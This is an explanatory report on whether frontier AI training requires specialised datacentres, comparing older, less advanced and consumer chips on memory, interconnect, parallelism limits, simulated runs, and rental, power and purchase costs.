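# Whether frontier AI training needs specialised datacentres, or can be done on older and cheaper hardware

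## What hardware are frontier models trained on now?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable, or the most computationally demanding, when it is released. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train these models in datacentres with tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed or adapted for neural network arithmetic. The chips sit close together, and most are only a few years old. The largest sites use as much electricity as a city.

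Several policies are based on the belief that frontier training needs this equipment. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI hardware, many proposals for monitoring AI also assume that frontier training will stay in large, easily tracked facilities. If a comparable model could be trained on chips from 2020, Chinese chips, or home gaming cards, these policies would achieve less than governments expect.

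### What the chips spend their time on

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each one from those before it. A forward pass produces the prediction. A backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly, once per batch of tokens. Epoch AI counts about 235,000 updates of some 63 million tokens each for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Each update starts from the result of the last, so in ordinary training the chips have to pool their results before the next batch can begin.

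Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and has grown in importance since 2024 because it produces models that reason at length before they answer. Typically, the model writes many attempts at the same problem, a program scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, and the update makes the better attempts more likely. The update uses the same arithmetic as earlier training, but the model must first generate all the attempts one token at a time, which takes more chip-hours than the backward pass. Some people argue from this difference that giant clusters are no longer necessary.

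Inference means running a finished model for its users. It needs only forward passes, and chips serving different users do not need to exchange results, so a company can spread the work over as many sites as it likes. Unlike in pretraining, memory speed often matters more than processor speed, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token but does relatively little arithmetic with each parameter.

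### Chips, memory and links

Nearly all of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into small pieces that a chip calculates at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were already good at this because drawing images requires similar calculations, and Nvidia turned its GPUs into the standard AI chip. To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, released in 2022. The H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's rating depends on the precision of those numbers, and is roughly twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones.

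AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in layers right beside the processor, to reduce the time the processor spends waiting for data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. A frontier model in training is too large for any single chip's memory. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill more than eight H100s, and training needs several times more memory for the intermediate results used to update them.

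The model therefore has to be spread across many chips, which exchange data over links called the interconnect. The fastest links are within a server or a rack of closely coupled servers. Other links between servers are around ten times slower, and an ordinary internet connection is several orders of magnitude slower still. Much of what makes a datacentre "specialised" is this cabling and its switches, which a list of chips leaves out.

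Because of this waiting, no cluster reaches its rated speed. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and 30% is a common assumption. Using that figure and 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s. A cluster with good chips and poor links can have a high rating but low utilisation, so the rating alone is a poor guide to what someone could train on it.

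Model design also affects what hardware is needed. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, called its active parameters, for each token. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 18 compared with using them all, but memory must still hold all 671 billion.

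### How much compute a frontier run takes

A simple rule gives the training compute, the total count of operations in a run. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass costs twice as much, which adds four. Hence

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is

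6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake gives 6 × 10²⁵, which would put the model far above the EU's threshold, when it is well below it. The rule covers pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, some of the extra computation that long texts require, and all the experiments and abandoned runs before the final one.

For most closed models, outsiders do not know either number. Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and estimates the compute of closed models from whatever evidence is available: the number of chips and the length of the run, executives' remarks about cost, or, failing those, benchmark scores. To estimate compute from benchmark scores, Epoch compares them with the scores of models whose compute is public. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor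 of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method put at 4.6 times the true figure. DeepSeek had trained that model with unusually little compute, so benchmark scores are a poor guide when a developer has managed with less hardware.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | chips and length of run |
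| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | parameters and tokens |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | remarks on cost; range 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | chips, length of run, company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
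| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate |

GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model, but it is a useful reference point because OpenAI trained it on a chip that is now an older one. It is usually said to have been trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, a 2020 chip with a rated speed a little under a third of the H100's. This is consistent with GPT-4's training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 25,000 A100s about 93 days at one-third utilisation. The Grok 4 figure is 24 times larger. It is consistent with Epoch AI's remark that the biggest training runs over the internet, at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, used about a thousand times less compute than the largest models of the day.

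No developer of a closed frontier model released in 2026 has published the model's training compute, but the capacity of available sites gives a rough idea of the upper limit. At Fairwater's estimated speed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take about 19 days, and one as large as GPT-4's about 19 hours. These figures don't account for the fact that training updates must happen in sequence and that companies split a site among many jobs. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt-scale site costs about $30 billion and could train a model using around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's training compute.

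Power is now the usual measure of a site's size, partly because it is harder to keep secret than the number of chips. Colossus, xAI's Memphis datacentre, draws over 300 megawatts for the more than 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic has rented there, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investors' analysis. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. By the end of 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were already building gigawatt-scale sites and linking them to each other. The largest single sites at that time each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly forty times the computing speed of the cluster usually said to have trained GPT-4. That was still less than 2% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents across Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. The world therefore has enough chips for many frontier runs, but it is hard to bring enough of them under one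 owner and connect them.

### What Claude runs on

Anthropic, which discloses more about its hardware than most developers, stated in April 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Nvidia's GPUs, with Amazon as its primary training partner. The main site of that partnership, in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses Trainium chips. Epoch AI gave the site as its example of the largest datacentres at the end of 2025. Amazon first installed Trainium2 chips there, each with about two thirds of the rated speed of an H100. One of the world's largest AI datacentres was therefore built with chips that were individually slower than the H100, which Nvidia had been selling since 2022.

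Google designed TPUs for machine learning from the start, not for graphics. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand to as many as one million TPUs, over a gigawatt of capacity, during 2026. It has since ordered several more gigawatts for 2027 onwards, 3.5 according to CNBC reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic also has a deal with Amazon for 5 gigawatts, and about one gigawatt of Nvidia capacity through Microsoft's cloud service.

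The latest figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for the use of Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic now also lists a fourth family of chips, AMD's GPUs. The AMD deal, for up to 2 gigawatts, dates only from July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Anthropic's April statement about training covered the other three families, so the new listing is not evidence that any Claude model was trained on AMD hardware. Most of the gigawatts in these announcements are ceilings or future deliveries, and adding them up would greatly overstate what Anthropic has running today. Anthropic has not disclosed how it divides its current work among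 the four families, or which models it trained on which chips.

A frontier developer can therefore do a large part of its work without Nvidia chips, or GPUs of any kind. It is less clear how far others could copy this. Anthropic describes its capacity as "a single, fungible pool" and says the software that steers work to the right chips took years to build. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst cited in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, thinks that moving between chip families remains difficult, more so for training than for inference, and that only the biggest AI companies have the resources for it. The three chip families used to train Claude also share the features listed above: lots of matrix arithmetic, HBM, and fast links to thousands of other chips. Claude's training is therefore little evidence about whether old or cheap hardware would be enough.

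### Three kinds of cheaper hardware, and four meanings of "can"

People who say that frontier training "doesn't need the latest chips" may have quite different substitutes in mind.

Older chips are datacentre chips from earlier generations, such as Nvidia's V100 (2017) and A100. They have high-bandwidth memory and fast interconnect, and engineers know how to run them in clusters of thousands. They are slower than current chips, have less memory, and do less computation per unit of electricity.

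Less advanced chips can be newly made. The main examples are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which are slower or less efficient than the best chips available because export controls prevent Huawei from using the best factories and memory. The doubts about these chips concern how many China can make and how well their software works, as well as their speed.

Consumer cards, the graphics cards in gaming computers, have fast processors for their price. But the Nvidia RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022, has only 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM in the H100 from the same year. It also lacks the H100's fast link to other cards. Millions of consumer cards exist, but most are in separate homes, connected only by home internet.

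The word "can" hides at least as much as the word "hardware". Four separate claims tend to travel under it:

- **The run is physically possible.** The model fits into the memory of the machines together, the machines can exchange what they need to exchange, and the calculation comes to an end. This is the weakest claim. Given enough chips and patience it covers a great deal.
- **Somebody can afford it.** That depends on who is paying. Remarks from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which many governments and companies could find. But the final run is a small part of what it takes to get there. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and most of it went to research and development, with less than a third going to customers, on the estimate of Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute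 goes to R&D*. Someone who copies a known recipe escapes much of that bill, and someone who has to find the recipe does not.
- **It finishes in time to compete.** Epoch AI puts the recent growth of frontier training compute at about five times a year. A group that needs two years longer than its rivals for the same run will release its model into a market where the leaders use 25 times as much. For the same reason "a Claude-level model" means nothing without a date: the estimates for Claude 3 Opus, of March 2024, and Claude Opus 4, of May 2025, differ by a factor of nine.
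- **It needs no large visible site.** A company with nothing to hide does not care about this. A government that wants to verify an agreement, or an actor who wants to evade one, cares about little else. Splitting a run among several big datacentres with dedicated fibre between them does not make it hard to find, since each is still a large building with a large power supply. Hiding it would take many small sites or ordinary homes, and there the interconnect is at its worst.

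## Could older chips do the same training at all?

Enough older datacentre chips could physically carry out any training run whose size outsiders have estimated so far. GPT-4, trained on A100s with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, shows this for runs of that size. For larger runs and older chips, the evidence comes mostly from simulations, which leave out breakdowns and many other practical problems. They support the claim that such a run is possible, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could manage it.

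### Fitting the model into memory

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter for the usual method of training. Two bytes hold the parameter as a 16-bit number, and two more hold its gradient, the correction that the backward pass computes for it. The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, uses the other 12 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter (4 bytes) and two running averages based on past gradients (8 bytes). Researchers still use this count, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026).

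For a model with a trillion parameters, then:

10¹² parameters × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes.

That would fill 200 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, 500 V100s with 32 gigabytes, or about 5,300 GTX 580s with 3 gigabytes. The GTX 580 is an Nvidia gaming card from 2010 that works in 32-bit numbers. Training on it also takes 16 bytes per parameter, because the parameter and the gradient take 4 bytes each and the optimiser needs no second copy of the parameter. All three counts are minimums, because the chips must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

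These numbers are small compared with clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and the model doesn't even have to fit in the chips' own memory. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) describes a system that keeps parameters, gradients and optimiser data in the server's ordinary memory and solid-state drives, and fetches each part when a chip needs it. This lets one server of 16 V100s hold a trillion-parameter model. But even at their full rated speed, 16 V100s would take more than 300 years to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-4. More chips are therefore needed mainly for speed, and they must be able to share the work to provide it.

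### Splitting one run over many chips

Developers have three main ways to divide a run, and large runs combine all of them.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each work through a different part of the batch. They exchange data only at the end of the batch, when they add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. A language model typically has around a hundred layers, and each token's numbers pass through them in order. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and so on. Each group sends its output to the next, and the backward pass runs through the groups in reverse order.

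Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across several chips. Each chip computes only a partial result, and these must be added together, so the chips have to exchange data in every layer, during both the forward and backward passes.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth way to divide the work, expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts and each token is sent to whichever chip holds the expert it needs. This also requires communication between chips in every layer.

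The amounts differ a great deal. Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, makes a convenient example. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, its developers used 64 copies, each divided into 8 pipeline stages with 8 chips sharing every layer, which makes 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Suppose that a model of this size has 100 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and trains on batches of about 4 million tokens in 16-bit numbers. The traffic then follows from formulas that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, set out for each form of parallelism:

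| Form of parallelism | What the chips exchange | How often | Data each chip receives per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (8 stages) | the output of a group of layers | at every stage boundary | about 3 GB |
| Data (64 copies) | gradients | once per update | about 11 GB |
| Tensor (8 chips per layer) | partial results | in every layer, both passes | about 70 GB |

At the A100's full rated speed, the arithmetic for one such update takes about 3.5 seconds. The links between A100 servers carry about 25 gigabytes per second to each chip, so sending the gradients over them would take less than half a second, and sending the tensor-parallel traffic would take nearly three seconds. The links inside a server are about twelve times faster, so the tensor-parallel traffic takes only a quarter of a second there. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server and use the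 other forms of parallelism between servers.

The combination works on real A100s. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues ran training updates for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s and reached 52% of the chips' rated speed. They didn't train the model to the end, but a complete run repeats the same steps.

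Pipelines have a weakness of their own, which is idle time. If the whole batch goes through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, only one stage is working at any moment and the other seven wait. Engineers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow each other through. With N stages and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

of the time. For 8 stages and 32 pieces that is 7/39, or 18%. Cleverer schedules postpone part of the backward pass to fill the gaps, and need only about twice as many pieces as stages to remove nearly all the waiting. But every piece makes the chip read its parameters from memory again, so very small pieces slow it down in a different way.

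### Why the batch size limits how many chips can help

Data and pipeline parallelism both split up the batch, so a larger batch can keep more chips busy. But the benefit of a larger batch eventually runs out. A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. Adding tokens to a small sample makes the estimate much better, but once the sample is large, more tokens mostly leave the direction of the update unchanged.

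The point at which this sets in is called the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph draw on a formula that McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018, in which the improvement from one update is

largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size).

An update at the critical batch size achieves half of the largest possible improvement, and an update at twice that size achieves two thirds. A developer who starts at the critical batch size and doubles both the chips and the batch therefore gets a third more progress from each update, for twice the computation.

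The critical batch size isn't fixed, which helps anyone training on many slow chips. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and found that it changes during training. When they started a 1-billion-parameter model on small batches and enlarged them as training went on, it reached a slightly better result than the original run, with 43% fewer updates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes earlier findings that the critical batch size grows with training compute, mostly because larger runs use more tokens.

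*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates the critical batch size, in tokens, as about 22.9 × D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens in the whole run. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 35 million. DeepSeek's actual batches were nearly twice as large, at about 63 million tokens. DeepSeek may have accepted some wasted compute to train faster, or the rule, which was fitted to much smaller runs, may not hold for one this large. No public measurement at that scale shows which explanation is right.

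There is also a limit to how finely chips can usefully divide the arithmetic. The work of multiplying two square tables grows with the cube of their side, while the data to be loaded grows only with the square, so halving the side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working in 8-bit numbers needs tables of roughly 900 by 900 to stay fully used. With smaller tables, it is mostly idle while data loads from memory.

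### A GPT-4-sized run on gaming cards from 2012

The most extreme test of older hardware so far is a simulation. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) asked how large a training run somebody could have organised with GTX 580 cards and an unlimited budget. Three researchers in Toronto had used two of these cards in 2012 to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of neural-network research, in under a week.

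The simulator used the card's specifications: 3 gigabytes of memory, 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 32-bit numbers, 8 gigabytes per second of data exchange within groups of eight cards, and 1 gigabyte per second between groups. It then searched for the best way to divide the work among the cards. The largest training run they could finish in three months, while staying above 80% of their best achievable utilisation, was 10²⁶ FLOP. This would take about 16 million cards, which would have cost about $5 billion at $300 each.

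The split was 1,024 copies of the model, each with 32 pipeline stages and 512 cards sharing every layer:

1,024 × 32 × 512 ≈ 16.8 million cards.

By these estimates, the cards have enough memory and speed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A dense model (one without experts) trained on that much compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, would have about 0.9 trillion parameters. One copy would need 15 terabytes of memory, and the 16,384 cards that share it have 49. Erdil and Besiroglu took 85% of rated speed as the card's practical maximum. At 80% of that maximum, or 68% of rated speed, all the cards together would do 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

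The run would still finish even if the card's latencies, the fixed delays before a calculation or message starts, were ten times higher than assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu had no figures for these latencies, so they assumed 5 microseconds for the network and 22.5 for each multiplication of two tables of numbers. At ten times those values, the delays would add up to less than a fifth of a second per update in a model with about 150 layers. A three-month run has nearly five seconds per update if it uses batches of 11 million tokens, the size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's scaling rule gives for a run this large. Utilisation would fall, because a pipeline runs into the same delays repeatedly.

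The other assumptions are harder to justify. Splitting a layer across 512 cards sends tensor-parallel traffic between 64 groups of cards, over slow links where developers normally avoid it. The simulation also assumes that every card runs at constant speed and never fails. With 16.8 million cards, one would break down about every nine seconds even if each lasted five years on average. At 244 watts each, the cards alone would draw about 4 gigawatts, several times the power of today's gigawatt sites. Nobody in 2012 could have built such a system, and probably nobody could have kept it running. The result does show that no property of a 2012 chip rules out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

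A training run of GPT-4's size would need about 2.5 million GTX 580s, or some $750 million at the simulation's price per card. That is less than twice the roughly $400 million that Erdil and Besiroglu give for GPT-4's A100s, before servers, network and electricity. Accounts of the simulation tend to overstate the difference. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts the cost of GPT-4-scale training on GTX 580s at about ten times that of modern hardware. It seems to compare the $400 million with the simulation's $5 billion, which is for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

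### How far each generation of chip can go

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the same kind of simulation for datacentre chips, plotting each type's utilisation against the size of a three-month run. Utilisation stays nearly flat over a long range and then drops, because larger runs need more chips, each chip does a smaller share of the work, and eventually moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. In the table below, the limit is the run size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The limits and the server specifications behind the other columns come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

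| Chip | Rated 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Multiply-adds a server can do per number received | Limit, dense model (FLOP) | Limit, mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 20,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 (2020) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 12,500 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 (2022) | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 19,800 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The V100 drops off sooner than the newer chips, with a limit about a tenth of the A100's or less, but the A100 drops off later than the H100. The Decoder's description of the curves, that older chips drop off sooner, is therefore right only about the V100. The limit depends on the balance between arithmetic speed and data movement. From the A100 to the H100, Nvidia roughly tripled the arithmetic speed but only doubled the speed of the memory and of the links between servers. An H100 server can do nearly 20,000 multiply-adds in the time it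 takes to receive one number from another server, compared with 12,500 for an A100 server, so it runs short of data sooner.

The V100 is about as unbalanced as the H100 and eight times slower. A run of the same size and length therefore needs eight times as many V100s, each doing one-eighth as much of the work as an H100 would. The problem is worse for the GTX 580, because it takes more than 600 cards to match the rated speed of one H100.

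Even the V100's limit is six times the largest estimate for a released model in the previous section, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About 1.7 million V100s could do as much arithmetic as Grok 4's training in three months at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt-scale site could manage a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is right at the V100's limit, so runs at the newest sites may be reaching sizes where V100s would start to waste a lot of their time.

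Runs beyond the limit are still possible, but they use their chips less efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, when links are the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips would each do half as much work, so the cluster would still be four times as fast. In their formula, the largest efficient run also grows with the square of its duration, so training for six months instead of three would quadruple it.

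I would rely on these curves more for comparing chips than for predicting how a real cluster will perform. The simulator finds the best possible division of work for a simplified model on chips that never fail. *Efficient Hardware Scaling and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Training of Language Models* reports diminishing returns in experiments with at most 2,048 H100s and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Utilisation on a real cluster can therefore start to fall at a far smaller scale than the simulated limits imply.

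### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's best guess is that utilisation on current chips begins to drop at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run. They find a second limit, the latency wall, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips cannot raise it.

The wall exists because the updates have to follow one another, and so do the layers within each update. Epoch AI works through the arithmetic for a model with 120 layers. Each layer involves two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and each of these takes at least 9 microseconds, counting both the chip's own start-up time and the network's delay. One update therefore takes at least

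4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds,

even on an infinitely large cluster. Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such updates. At 4 million tokens per update and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that could finish has about 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, nearly 8,000 times fewer than the latency limit allows, so latency has not stopped anyone from using old chips.

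Both limits depend on assumptions that could be far off, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for errors of one or two orders of magnitude. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding about how to get the best model from a given amount of compute. Many developers now train smaller models on much more text, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. For the same compute and batch size, this requires more updates, so training reaches the wall at a smaller scale.

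Larger batches would have the opposite effect, and probably a bigger one. The baseline assumes a batch of 4 million tokens at GPT-3's scale that grows only with the sixth root of training compute. If the critical batch size instead follows the D^0.47 rule, Epoch AI finds that utilisation holds until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With an even steeper rule that DeepSeek published in 2024, the figure is 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Fewer, wider layers would also help, but the pair found little research on how much this would reduce model quality.

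If the baseline is right and the largest training runs grow fivefold each year from Grok 4 in July 2025, they would reach the first limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in late 2027. From then on, developers with the newest chips would face the same waste that V100 owners would face at a seventh of that size.

### What newer chips add besides speed

Some of the advantage of newer chips comes from the number formats they support. The V100 does its fast arithmetic in FP16, a 16-bit format with such a narrow range that very small gradients round to zero. Engineers get around this by scaling the numbers up before the backward pass and down again afterwards. The A100 added BF16, which also has 16 bits but covers the same range as a 32-bit number, with fewer digits. The H100 added the 8-bit FP8, and the next generation, Blackwell, added the 4-bit FP4. Going from 8 to 4 bits roughly doubles the rated speed again,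 and shorter numbers also use less memory and less bandwidth between chips.

None of these formats is essential. An older chip can do the same multiplication in a longer format that is more precise than necessary, and the owner can make up for the lost speed by using two or four times as many chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, which have no fast FP8 arithmetic.

Using more chips can make up for less memory on each one just as well, as the chip counts for a trillion-parameter model show. More memory per chip is still convenient, because a model that fits on fewer chips needs less splitting, so less data has to move between them.

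The size of the tightly linked group is harder to replace. A standard V100, A100 or H100 server has eight chips on fast links. Nvidia also sells equipment that extends the H100's fast links to 32 servers, and its Blackwell racks join 72 chips in one group. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that such links raise the limit for H100s from about 10²⁸ to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Adding older chips makes up for only part of this difference. Each added chip brings its own links, which raises the cluster's total capacity, but every chip then has to exchange more data per operation.

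Using more V100s can make up most of their shortfall in arithmetic, memory and links, but it can't reduce latency, because each chip's delay stays the same. However, Epoch AI finds that latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of hardware performance since the V100 came out in 2017, so latency is where the V100 is least behind.

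## What would older chips cost in money, power and time?

A training run of Grok 4's estimated size would cost about twice as much on rented V100s as on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024. It would also need about five times as much electrical power. Many governments and large companies could provide the extra money and power. Getting enough chips is harder. To finish in a hundred days, the run would need more V100s than have ever been in service worldwide, or about a fifth to a quarter of all A100s.

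### One run on four generations of chip

Suppose a developer wants to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster needs a combined rated speed of

5 × 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4) ≈ 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Dividing this by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips. The speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). They are "dense" speeds, which count only the operations the chip performs. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high for its recent chips by assuming that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.

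| Chip | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Rated power (W) | Chips needed | Power, chips only | Power, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 300 | 1,160,000 | 350 MW | 690 MW |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 464,000 | 185 MW | 370 MW |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 700 | 146,000 | 100 MW | 205 MW |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 65 MW | 130 MW |

The last column is double the one before it because Epoch AI finds that a datacentre draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. The extra power goes to other server parts, the network, cooling and losses in the power supply. Colossus matches this estimate, at 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, twice the H100's rating. The V100 cluster would need more than double the power of Colossus.

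Two of the assumptions favour the older chips. One is that all four chips reach the same utilisation, although a run on V100s has to be split much more finely. The other is that all four train in 16-bit numbers, although the two newer chips could switch to 8-bit numbers, which would nearly halve the number needed.

### Rent and electricity

The simplest way to price the run is by the cost of renting the chips. The rents below are November 2026 medians from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which collects the hourly prices that cloud companies post for each chip. The electricity bills assume 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and chips that run at full rated power throughout. Rent normally includes electricity, so adding the two costs would count electricity twice.

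| Chip | Rent per chip-hour | Rent for the whole run | Electricity used | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $0.99 | $2.75 billion | 1,670 GWh | $133 million |
| A100 | $1.94 | $2.16 billion | 890 GWh | $71 million |
| H100 | $3.92 | $1.38 billion | 490 GWh | $39 million |
| B200 | $7.99 | $1.23 billion | 310 GWh | $25 million |

Electricity makes little difference to the total. Even at 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the V100s would cost only about a seventh as much as renting them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also found that energy was a small part of the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-4. Energy accounted for 2–6% and computing hardware for 47–64%, with research staff making up the rest. It is harder to get enough power in one place, since few sites can supply 690 megawatts.

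The cost of a training run depends on the price of the chips and their hosting relative to their speed. A V100 is 8 times cheaper per hour than a B200 but 18 times slower, so it costs more for the same work. To match the B200's cost on this run, V100s would have to rent for 44 cents an hour and A100s for $1.11. Owners could probably afford to charge that little, as a V100 uses only about 5 cents of electricity an hour, including overheads. They can charge more because other customers will pay it, such as someone with a small job who needs one card for an afternoon and has no use for the full speed of a B200.

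Posted prices are a rough guide for an order this large. Sarı's index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, mixes versions of a chip with different memory and links, and doesn't show whether a provider could supply thousands of chips on one fast network. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers, gives contract prices. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At $2.35, the H100 run would cost about $825 million. B200s presumably also cost less on contract than at posted prices.

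It would still be hard to rent so many chips for just 100 days. SemiAnalysis struggled to find even 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, and half the providers it asked had sold out completely. AI companies get clusters of tens of thousands of current chips by signing four- or five-year contracts. A developer who wanted to do this run on B200s would therefore have to commit to far more than $1.23 billion, and find other uses for the chips afterwards.

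### Buying the chips instead

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI. At $35,000 each, the 64,000 B200s would cost about $2.25 billion. The H100s would cost about $3.7 billion at roughly $25,000 each, the average Nvidia has received per chip. To cost less in total than the B200s, second-hand A100s would have to sell for less than about $4,900 each, and V100s for less than about $1,900.

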